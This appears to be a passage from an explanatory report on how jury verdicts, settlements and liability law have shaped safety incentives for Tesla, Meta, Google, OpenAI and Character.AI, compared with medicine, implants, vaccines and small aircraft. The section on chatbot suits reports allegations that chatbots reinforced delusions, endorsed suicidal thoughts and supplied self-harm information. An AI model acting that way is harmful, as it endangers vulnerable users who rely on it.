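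Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. Leaving aside legal costs and any effect on other cases, refusing made sense only if Tesla thought the chance of a $243 million verdict was below about one in four. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, says they asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say is the limit under Florida law. The $200 million in punitive damages is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about 1.5 times the total loss, so the result may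 depend on which figure the court uses.

The size of the punitive award matters a great deal for deterrence. Take the earlier developer whose product could cause a $100 million accident, and suppose it expects to pay the same share of the loss as Tesla after every accident, however careful it was:

| What the company pays | Amount in *Benavides* | Share of the total loss | Cheapest level of care for the developer |
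|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $42.6 million | 33% | None |
| Compensation plus three times as much in punitive damages | $170.4 million | 132% | Moderate |
| The full verdict | $242.6 million | 188% | High |

Comparative fault alone would give the developer too little reason to take care, while the full verdict would lead it to overspend on safety. But if only one in three accidents ended in a verdict like this, the full amount would bring the developer back to moderate care, and the reduced amount would lead it to take none.

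### The trials Tesla won

Tesla had won two earlier jury trials over Autopilot, both in California state courts in 2023. In the first, a driver, Justine Hsu, said that her Model S had swerved into a curb in Los Angeles and that the airbag had injured her face. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the software could not drive the car by itself. In the second, Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles and hit a tree, killing him and badly injuring two passengers. A Riverside jury voted nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

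Hsu was driving the car, whereas Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. Marquette Law School's commentary notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who bears 67% of the fault would collect nothing. An AI developer's liability could therefore depend heavily on whether its system injures the user or somebody else. But blameless victims can still lose, as Lee's passengers did. The Riverside jury in their case was deciding whether the car had a manufacturing defect, not whether Tesla should have designed Autopilot differently, and Tesla disputed that Autopilot was on.

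One loss in three trials is weak evidence of Tesla's underlying chances. Its true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91% even if the three cases were a random sample, which they are not, because Tesla has settled many others. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled a suit over a pedestrian's death in June 2026, and another in September over the death of a Model S driver whose car hit a parked fire truck at about 70 miles per hour. In the fire truck case, a judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed.

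### The Los Angeles trial of Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube had negligently harmed a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., or Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said she became addicted and that this worsened her mental health problems. Her case was a bellwether for thousands of similar claims. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial.

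To get around Section 230, Kaley's lawyers focused on the platforms' design rather than users' posts. They blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and notifications, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The companies objected throughout the trial that this evidence was really about content, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports.

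The jurors heard evidence for about a month and, as Newsday reported, deliberated for more than a week. They found that each company's negligence had been a substantial factor in causing Kaley's harm, and awarded $3 million in compensation. They also found that the companies had acted with malice, which led to a short second phase, described by Audacy, in which they awarded $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the $6 million was $4.2 million, according to Fortune (2026).

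The verdict was formally about design, but the jurors' comments afterwards suggest that they were also judging the people who ran the companies. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that they did not find Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credible. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes one juror as saying, "We wanted them to feel it." A company could improve its executives' testimony without making its product safer.

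The $3 million was a small sum if the aim was to hurt the companies financially. RTÉ reported that Meta's shares closed up 0.3% and those of Google's parent rose 0.2%. The verdict matters more for what it implies about the other claims. Mekelburg (2026), in *Meta Stares Down Trillion-Dollar Threat as Landmark Social Media Trial Begins*, counts more than 3,000 pending personal injury claims against social media companies. If each cost Meta $4.2 million, the total would be at least $12.6 billion.

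The next bellwether is a reason for caution about such multiplication. A 15-year-old boy from Florida was due to go to trial in Los Angeles on July 27. YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with him, and he then dropped his claim against Meta without receiving anything from it. His lawyers cited the overall success of the litigation and his worries about a grueling trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). The first two bellwethers therefore cost Meta $4.2 million in total, all of it from the first.

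Even the $4.2 million is not final. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but Meta appealed in July and Google said it would too.

### New Mexico's penalties

One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million. This was a civil penalty, not tort damages, though news reports often mention the two verdicts together. New Mexico sued under its Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, and the money did not compensate any particular child for an injury. Penalties under such laws can add up quickly because courts count violations, and a company with millions of users can commit many.

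The New Mexico jury mainly judged what Meta had said and what it had concealed. CBS News reports that the jurors worked through a checklist of allegations, considering whether specific statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri, and Meta's global head of safety had misled users. They also agreed that Meta had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The jury decided in a day after a trial of nearly seven weeks, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026). The Los Angeles jury, which also had to decide whether the apps had harmed one particular woman, took more than a week.

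In October 2026, Meta faced a far larger penalty, $25 billion, in another New Mexico case after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy. The case concerned the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, notes that legal experts expect an appeal court to reduce the penalty and that many of the facts became public nearly ten years earlier. Even a penalty this large may have little influence on managers' decisions if they expect it to come a decade later.

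Verdicts like these give an AI developer a reason to make sure its public claims about safety are true, which it could do by improving the product or by making fewer claims. If a company says nothing about its testing, a consumer protection jury has less to check, but a negligence jury could still ask whether the testing was good enough.

### Two trials that ended in settlement

Meta faced two more trials brought by states in the summer of 2026, and neither produced a verdict. A Tennessee jury heard opening statements on July 27. According to Swift (2026), *Meta executive, Tennessee expert offer different views of teen protection priorities*, the state's lawyers showed jurors an internal chat suggesting Meta had weighed protections for teenagers against publicity and return on investment. A Meta executive testified that teenagers' safety and privacy were top priorities, and cited extra staff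 and sacrifices the business had made. The chat resembles the cost-benefit memos that angered jurors in car cases, but the parties settled on August 26, so nobody knows how this jury would have reacted.

The other trial opened in federal court in Oakland, California, on August 18, as part of a case brought by 29 states. Its jury was only advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would have made the final findings of fact. The states' lawyers estimated the possible penalties at about $193 billion, while Meta calculated a theoretical maximum of $1.4 trillion.

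On August 25, the jurors saw a July 2023 chat among members of an Instagram team (MLex, 2026). The team was preparing a presentation for Mosseri and another executive when company lawyers began to edit it. The lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about eating disorders 2.5 times as often as adults did. They also changed "worried" to "care deeply" in a statement about how teenagers and parents felt about social media. One employee guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify.

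If that guess was right, this was defensive documentation that backfired. The states obtained the full chat during the trial because Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the lawyers had been giving business advice, which attorney-client privilege does not protect. The edited presentation then became evidence of concealment, much as the missing crash data had in Miami. In Meta's defense, the team's manager testified that the figures remained later in the presentation and that the meeting led to new protections for teenagers. Mosseri said that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information.

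Meta settled the next day. Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* highlights the timing, but the chat can hardly have been the only cause. Lawyers do not negotiate terms this detailed with dozens of states overnight, and Meta also risked an enormous penalty.

Meta's main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion. Meta will pay $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar terms. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), most teenagers will be limited to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and will lose access between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor will check compliance. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the agreement does not affect claims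 by individuals or schools.

The settlement is the clearest case so far of litigation changing a technology product. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, calling it "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". Others they interviewed were less impressed. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the agreement leaves in place infinite scroll, one of the features at issue in the Los Angeles trial. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified for the states, wanted Meta to be required to show, through independent measurement, that harm had fallen.

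The settlement is weaker evidence about tort juries. State governments won it under consumer protection and privacy laws, and no injured person could claim the penalties. The Los Angeles verdict may have helped bring about the settlement by showing Meta how jurors responded to its witnesses and documents, but its effect can't be separated from that of the New Mexico verdict a day earlier.

### The suits over chatbots

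No jury appears to have decided an injury suit over a chatbot by the start of December 2026. KQED reported on December 1 that families were still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco. Private plaintiffs have brought at least two dozen injury suits against OpenAI alone:

- A California court ordered the coordination of twelve cases in February 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.
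- Four more plaintiffs sued in San Francisco in October, including the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died. Their lawyers expect these suits to join the twelve, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report.
- Families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in April over a school shooting there, and others followed by September.
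- Other suits concern a shooting at Florida State University and a murder-suicide.

Eight states also sued OpenAI in October, after Florida did in June. Like the New Mexico case against Meta, the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. Because they cite OpenAI's own admissions about agents that went wrong, the suits may discourage AI companies from disclosing such incidents.

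The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, and Google after her son died by suicide. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service, not a product, and that the chatbot's output was protected speech. It likened her claim to suits over music, films and video games that courts had dismissed, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The judge let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned specific design features, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

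Garcia's case never reached a jury because she and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. By October, Character.AI's maker was in Chapter 11 bankruptcy, where a group of states is trying to protect its own claims (Tennessee Attorney General, 2026). Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves injured people competing with its other creditors. A developer in that position is nearly judgment-proof, and a large verdict against it would mainly be a warning to richer companies.

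OpenAI has not yet faced a comparable test on the merits in the cases described here. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the murder-suicide case while a related state case continued, but the decision concerned only the overlap between the two, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", so it may make the argument that failed in *Garcia*. Plaintiffs may also find it hard to identify a safer design, since engineers do not program individual answers. Discovery could help them by revealing which safeguards OpenAI had considered or found feasible.

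The two groups of shooting cases could give OpenAI opposing incentives. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the families' strongest allegation is that OpenAI did know. They say it had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning", as Michigan Public (2026) reported, and did not tell the police. The later suits add that executives responsible for public relations overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputes this version of its decision.

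Monitoring users could therefore become a legal risk, as safety testing can, unless juries ask whether a careful company would have monitored them. A jury could also credit OpenAI for its monitoring and decide only whether it responded reasonably.

### How the verdicts compare with the experiments

The Miami jurors in *Benavides* gave McGee twice as much fault as Tesla, consistent with experiments in which people tend to blame the human more when a human and a machine share control. They still assigned the company a much larger share than Avery's participants did after crashes that followed a handoff. Avery's participants read short reports, while the jurors heard lawyers explain how Tesla could have kept McGee's attention on the road.

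The amounts also fit the finding by Kahneman and colleagues that people agree about outrage more than about dollars. Both juries thought the conduct deserved punishment, but the Miami jury chose $200 million, about 67 times the $3 million chosen in Los Angeles. Part of the gap reflects the harm, since Benavides died and Tesla was ordered to pay 14 times as much compensation as Kaley was awarded. In the court records that Eisenberg and colleagues studied, a 14-fold difference in compensation would typically go with punitive damages about nine times as large.

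Wealth does not explain the difference. Meta and Google are among the richest companies in the world, so a jury that wanted to make rich defendants pay could have awarded far more than $3 million. Marchant and Bazzi predicted large punitive damages against makers of automated cars, which happened in Miami but not in Tesla's two California trials.

None of these trials can measure hindsight bias, because they had no comparison group judging in advance. The plaintiffs also relied less on hindsight than those in the flood and railroad experiments, because they could point to earlier crashes or to research the company had done on its own users before the lawsuits.

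The verdicts do not show whether a more careful company would have paid less, which is the most important question for safety investment. Tesla's warnings seem to have persuaded the jurors in Hsu's case, and Tesla lost in Miami despite its warnings, but the two cases are hard to compare because the crashes, claims and victims were all different. In Tennessee, an expert criticized parental controls that few families used, and the Oakland jury learned that only a third of teenagers were aware of Instagram's "Take a Break" feature. Plaintiffs' lawyers in these two cases evidently expected jurors to consider whether a safeguard works, not just whether it exists. If jurors do, companies would have more reason to invest in effective safeguards than in features built for show, but both cases settled before the jurors reached a verdict.

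## How other industries responded to liability

Juries have decided too few cases about software to show whether careful companies pay less. Medicine and manufacturing have decades of records. Sometimes liability changed for one group of doctors or companies but not for a similar group, so researchers could compare how the two behaved. Many studies of doctors are about damages caps, state laws that limit what a patient can recover for malpractice, usually for pain and suffering. If the prospect of verdicts makes hospitals safer, they should become less safe after a cap lowers their liability.

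### Patient safety after damages caps

Zabinski and Black (2022) found in *The deterrent effect of tort law* that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states capped damages. Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. According to Jotwell's review of an earlier version of the paper, Zabinski and Black used billing records to count preventable injuries in those states' hospitals and in 26 states that adopted no cap in the period. These injuries increased by 10% to 15% after the caps.

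The increase was gradual, and deaths did not rise. Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals, reports that the increase included both errors that often lead to suits, such as leaving an object inside a patient, and errors that rarely do, such as catheter infections. Black suggests that hospitals became less willing to invest in safety once the risk of suits fell. He also says that doctors may have attempted riskier procedures, which would increase injuries even if nobody became less careful. Some other change in the five states' health systems could also explain the result, and billing records miss many injuries.

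The result is surprising because malpractice law puts little direct pressure on doctors. Jotwell's review notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that a doctor's insurance premium rarely depends on that doctor's own record. A large AI developer that pays much of its own settlements would bear more of the cost of each injury than a doctor does.

Most other research has found no such effect. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the evidence on whether greater liability is associated with better care. Of the twelve studies that used measures such as safety indicators or patient satisfaction, seven found no link and five found one in some analyses. Those seven studies do not refute Zabinski and Black, because a study with imprecise estimates can miss a real effect, but they are a good reason not to base a forecast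 on the 10% to 15% figure.

The content of the legal standard may matter more than the size of awards. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no decline in the quality of care after states capped damages, but some evidence of improvement when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) notes that the improvement came in areas where care had been poor, with no detectable change elsewhere.

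Courtemanche and Garuccio also reviewed findings on childbirth outcomes after states limited joint and several liability, under which one defendant can owe the whole award. They count six findings of better outcomes, three of no effect and none of worse outcomes. One possible reason is that doctors take more care when they cannot leave a wealthier hospital to pay their share of the award. The same reasoning would apply to an AI deployer that can pay its share of the damages, but not to a start-up that lacks the money to pay.

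Rubin and Shepherd studied accidents in general and reached the opposite conclusion from Zabinski and Black. They compared states' accidental death rates, excluding motor vehicle deaths, and found that the liability limits states adopted between 1981 and 2000 were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them, and that people take more care when they expect less compensation. The study can't confirm either explanation because it compares death rates rather than what companies did.

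### How anesthesiologists learned from claims

Anesthesiology is the best-known case of a profession becoming safer under pressure from malpractice claims. In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid to injured patients, according to *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999). Their premiums rose sharply. In 1984 the society's president started several safety programs. In one, volunteer anesthesiologists read insurers' files on closed claims, which contained medical records, testimony and expert reviews. The project removed anything that identified the doctor, patient or hospital.

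Among the first 900 claims, the researchers found 14 healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped during spinal anesthesia. Six died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. No single hospital would have seen enough of these cases to notice a pattern. The researchers suspected that ordinary heart massage sent too little blood to the brain in these patients, and recommended giving epinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, much earlier.

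Breathing problems caused a larger share of the deaths and brain damage. Often the patient was getting too little air, or the breathing tube had gone into the esophagus instead of the windpipe. Anesthesiologists can detect these problems in time with a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. The society considered the claims data when it wrote standards requiring such monitoring. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reported that some insurers then gave discounts to anesthesiologists who followed the standards.

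Death and brain damage made up 56% of claims for injuries in the 1970s but only 31% in the early 1990s. Claims over insufficient air and misplaced tubes became less common, while claims over tubes that were difficult to insert, which monitors do not prevent, stayed about as common. This contrast supports the idea that monitoring helped.

Cheney warns that malpractice claims cannot prove that anesthesia became safer. Nobody knew how many anesthetics the insured doctors had given, so the project could not calculate the risk per operation. The share of severe claims could also have fallen because more people sued over minor injuries, although falling premiums suggest that severe injuries did decline. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, reexamined the published death rates to ask whether the specialty's reputation for safety was "model or myth".

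It is also unclear how much of the improvement was due to liability. Posner (2001) recalls in *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* that premiums rose as patient safety was getting new emphasis, and the monitors were becoming available at about the same time. Obstetricians faced soaring premiums too, so cost alone does not explain why anesthesiologists responded as they did. Lawsuits at least gave anesthesiologists a financial motive and a collection of detailed accident reports.

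AI developers could copy the method and improve on it by using their logs to count how often people used a system as well as how often it failed. Anonymity would be harder to preserve. The project drew on insurers that covered about 14,500 doctors, but there are only a few large AI developers, so a reader could probably guess which one was responsible for an unusual failure. Claims also took about five years to close and enter the database, and an AI developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

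### Research into safer products

A manufacturer can reduce its liability by redesigning its product, which usually requires research. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* that liability raised manufacturers' research intensity by 15% at the average level of liability costs. Low to moderate levels also led to more new products, but very high levels led to fewer. The link with research was stronger for products than for manufacturing processes, which makes sense if plaintiffs mostly challenge a product's design.

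The study measured research and new products, not injuries, so some of the extra research may not have made products safer. Industries that depend on new products may also spend more on research and attract more suits. The result suggests the same verdict could have opposite effects on two AI products. A $5 million annual legal bill might push a company with a large chatbot business to improve its safeguards but lead a small seller of AI medical advice to close.

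Galasso and Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* examines a case in which companies invested specifically in safety. In late 2009, news media widely reported that CT scanners had exposed patients to too much radiation. Makers of radiation equipment then developed more technology to reduce exposure and released more new products. *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, by the same researchers, explains that companies' patents shifted toward radiation safety relative to other qualities, such as sharper images.

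Publicity triggered this response, with no change in liability law. Companies may have expected lawsuits, but their customers also suddenly cared about radiation. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) points out that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and how well they protect the company in court. An AI developer has a commercial reason to fix failures that its customers notice, but less reason to prevent harm to strangers, such as the victims of a fraud committed with its model. Liability could therefore add more incentive to prevent harm to strangers.

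### Tests that mainly protect the doctor

Doctors can also respond to liability with defensive medicine, which means ordering or avoiding care out of fear of being sued. Ordering a scan only to have the result on file is close to defensive documentation, and refusing to perform a risky operation is a form of withdrawal.

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) examined the records of elderly Medicare patients treated in hospital for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. It compared trends in states that limited malpractice liability with trends in states that did not. Direct limits, such as damages caps, reduced hospital spending by 5% to 9% without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. A later account, *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler, 1999), put the cost of the extra treatment given without such limits at more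 than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

Kessler and McClellan counted only new heart attacks and heart failure as complications, so a forgotten surgical sponge or an infected catheter would not have appeared in their results. They could therefore be right that liability causes wasteful treatment even if Zabinski and Black are right that it prevents injuries.

Later studies of spending are less consistent. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe two in which damages caps increased Medicare spending on services outside its hospital program. The Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine, Revisited* explains that the risk of a suit can discourage doctors from performing risky procedures that pay well, so a cap could lead them to perform more. From more than 100 findings, Courtemanche and Garuccio still conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce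 the use of many services without generally harming patients. A hospital association funded their review.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, had an unusually clean comparison because some patients could not sue. Between 2003 and 2013, active-duty members of the US military could not sue over treatment at military hospitals, but their families could, and so could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. Military hospitals might treat patients differently for other reasons, so Frakes and Gruber checked whether the difference between military and civilian hospitals was larger for service members than for families. For instance, if care at military hospitals cost 8% less for service members and 3% less for families, they would attribute the five-point difference to the bar on suits. They also used the closure of some military hospitals, which moved service members to places where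 they could sue.

*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2018) reports that when service members could not sue their military doctors, spending on their hospital care was about 5% lower and diagnostic testing was 22% lower, with no measurable harm to their health. The effect could differ elsewhere, because military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary and service members are unusually healthy. Frakes and Gruber, who did the research, call their evidence "suggestive".

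Doctors' fear doesn't closely follow their legal risk. A review article also titled *Defensive Medicine* reports that 68% of doctors said they practiced defensive medicine in the five states with the highest malpractice risk, compared with 64% in the five with the lowest. The lawsuit itself may frighten doctors as much as the damages, since insurance covers the damages but can't give back the time they spend on a case. Kessler estimates that cutting the burden of defending claims by a quarter would make heart patients' treatment about 6% less intensive.

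AI developers have less reason than doctors to test too much. Developers pay for their own tests, whereas a patient's health insurance pays most of the cost of an extra scan. Tests can also hurt a developer in court, where a scan usually helps the doctor. The closest AI equivalent of a needless scan would be a cheap automated test that the developer already knows its model will pass.

### Suppliers that stopped selling

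In the early 1990s, the makers of ordinary plastics faced a surge in lawsuits over medical implants. Vitek, which made jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon, had gone bankrupt after the implants failed, and patients sued DuPont instead. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers that it was changing its policy on supplying implant makers, blaming "unpredictable and excessive costs". Galasso and Luo reprint the letter in an appendix to their study.

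Suppose a plastic supplier earns $100,000 a year from implant makers and expects to spend $1 million a year defending lawsuits. It will stop selling to them even if the implants are worth hundreds of millions of dollars to patients. It could try to charge more, since the plastic is a tiny part of an implant's price, but it can't easily set a price that covers an unpredictable loss.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that suppliers' liability had a large negative effect on innovation in implants, but no significant effect on the suppliers' own patents for the polymers they sold. The suppliers, who feared the suits, therefore lost little, while much of the harm fell on their customers and future patients. Public alarm about implants and closer federal scrutiny came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the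 suppliers' decisions. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials from such suits.

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that device makers themselves also introduced fewer new products in categories that had attracted lawsuits, including companies that had not been sued. The companies did not cut back in other categories or slow their patenting. Lawsuits may not be the only cause, because the defects behind them could also put off customers or regulators. In a Cato Institute brief of the same title, Galasso and Luo caution that there is surprisingly little evidence that liability chills innovation in general, and that two earlier studies found the opposite.

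Winning in court does not always keep a product on the market. Viscusi recounts that the drug company Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending suits over its Copper-7 contraceptive device, which it stopped selling in the United States in 1986. He also cites a 1990 National Academy of Sciences report, which concluded that the country had fallen a decade behind Europe in new contraceptives, partly because of liability costs.

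Doctors can withdraw by moving or changing specialty. In one study that Courtemanche and Garuccio describe, damages caps increased the number of doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, but not in those with a low risk. Population growth or a stronger economy can't easily explain that difference, because either should have affected both groups of specialties.

### Childhood vaccines

The combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough) often caused fevers and occasionally seizures. In 1982 a television documentary blamed the vaccine for permanent brain damage. Families filed nine suits against the vaccine's makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability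 at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine, and federal officials advised doctors to postpone some booster doses.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a fund to compensate injured children without proof that anyone was at fault. A tax on each dose now finances the fund. Families must apply to it before they can sue, and officials decide their claims without a jury.

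Companies also left the vaccine business for reasons other than lawsuits. Vaccines earned little compared with other drugs, government buyers bargained hard over prices, and meeting federal manufacturing rules was expensive. Companies had been leaving before the suits multiplied, and some continued to leave after the 1986 law. Shortages of several childhood vaccines returned in 2001 and 2002. The rush of suits still seems the best explanation for the crisis over this vaccine, because it fits both the timing and the companies' estimates of their losses.

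The effect on safety is harder to judge. Japan began using a pertussis vaccine with fewer side effects in 1981, and American regulators approved one for infants in 1996, ten years after Congress had reduced the companies' exposure to juries. The earlier suits may have encouraged research into it, but the companies evidently didn't need the full threat of jury verdicts to finish developing it.

Careful manufacturing could not have protected the companies from many of these suits. Doctors gave the vaccine to nearly every American infant, at an age when some children develop seizures and brain disorders anyway, and later research cast serious doubt on its link to permanent brain damage. Similarly, some of the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots will become seriously ill or die by suicide whatever the chatbot says, so juries will sometimes have to decide whether the chatbot caused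 the harm. Chat logs will give them evidence about the particular user that juries in the vaccine cases did not have.

### Small aircraft

American companies shipped 17,811 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed liability. Planes can fly for decades, so a manufacturer could be sued over one it had sold 30 years earlier, which several owners had since repaired.

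The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against the makers of small planes and parts more than 18 years old. It still allowed suits by people injured on the ground and suits against companies that had hidden safety information from the federal regulator. Cessna resumed production, as it had promised to do if the law passed. By 2000, American shipments had recovered to about 2,800 a year.

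That was still only about a sixth of the 1978 figure, so liability probably doesn't explain the whole decline. About 90% of the fall between 1978 and 1994 had happened by 1983, during a period of expensive fuel, high interest rates and recession. Buyers could also choose from the many durable planes left over from the 1970s, and a tax change in 1986 made new ones less attractive to businesses. A strong economy helped sales recover in the late 1990s. Cessna's return is better evidence of the law's effect than the national totals, because the company had tied its decision to the law in advance.

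The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the 18-year cutoff to study safety. They found that accidents became about 14% less likely for planes whose manufacturers no longer faced lawsuits, apparently because owners took more care. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night and filed more flight plans. This makes sense for old aircraft, because the manufacturer can do little to improve a plane it sold decades ago, but the pilot can decide not to fly it in bad weather.

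An AI developer can keep changing a model that runs on its own computers, or switch it off, so a similar cutoff on liability would remove a much more useful incentive than it did in aviation. A model that anyone can download is more like an old Cessna, because its developer can't recall it and later users may have altered it heavily.

### Which conditions AI developers share

Four conditions help explain why liability produced better monitoring in one industry and shortages in another. The entries below are rough judgments based on the cases above.

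| Industry | Can outsiders check precautions? | Are the standards clear? | Can the defendant pay? | Does one supplier's exit matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiology | Yes, for monitoring | Yes, once the society wrote them | Usually, through insurance | Mainly where doctors are scarce |
| Implant materials | Partly, but the supplier doesn't design the implant | No, for what a supplier owed patients | The supplier could, but Vitek could not | Yes, with few suppliers |
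| Childhood vaccines in the 1980s | Yes, for manufacturing | Yes, but meeting them did not prevent suits | Not if most claims had succeeded | Yes, with one maker left |
| Small aircraft | Partly, since pilots and mechanics also affect safety | Yes, for design approval | Only with difficulty | Less, because used planes were available |
| AI developers | Partly | Not yet | Large ones can for most injuries | It depends on the use |

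Insurers could reward anesthesiologists for using monitors because their use is easy to verify. Some AI precautions are also easy to verify, such as a block on any dose above a safe limit or a rule that an agent must ask before deleting files. Insurers would find it much harder to judge whether testers had looked in the right places. Liability may therefore lead developers to favor precautions they can easily demonstrate, even where less visible work would prevent more harm.

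Anesthesiologists could also require two specific devices that addressed common causes of death. AI developers have no equivalent that works across medical advice, coding agents and chatbots for teenagers. Narrower standards may be more realistic. For example, if experts agreed on how to test whether a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses, a jury could ask whether the company had run the test and fixed the problems it found. But the vaccine makers met federal standards and still faced ruinous claims, so a standard protects a careful company only if courts give enough weight to compliance.

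Like DuPont, a large AI developer supplies many small companies that could not pay for a serious injury, so it is the obvious target for lawsuits when one of them fails. But DuPont earned almost nothing from implants, while selling access to models is central to many AI developers' business. A developer is therefore unlikely to stop supplying other companies altogether. It could more easily forbid them to use its model for medicine or other risky purposes, and some of those companies might not have the time or money to switch to another supplier.

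The public would lose less if one AI developer withdrew than it did when only one company made the pertussis vaccine, because several developers sell capable models and others release them for anyone to download. That protection weakens if all the major developers fear the same kind of suit and abandon the same use, as device makers partly did after suits over their category of product. People would then turn to whatever remained. If the major developers' models refused to discuss medicines, someone with a fever might ask a downloaded model that has no safeguards and no company behind it to pay for any harm.

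## What AI developers have done under the threat of lawsuits

Families began suing over chatbots in October 2024. AI developers have since added safeguards, and some have taken products away from certain users. No jury had decided a chatbot injury case when they acted, so juries can have influenced them only through the verdicts that companies, lawyers and insurers expected. That influence is hard to isolate because a suit over a teenager's death usually brings news coverage and questions from regulators within weeks, and companies rarely say whether the suit, the coverage or the regulators made them act.

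### Safeguards added after the first suits

On October 22, 2024, the day Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, Character.AI announced several safety measures. They included a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line when they type certain phrases about self-harm, a notice after an hour of continuous chat, and changes meant to keep sensitive content away from minors. The company can't have built all this in a day, so the suit probably had more to do with when it announced the measures than with why it developed them.

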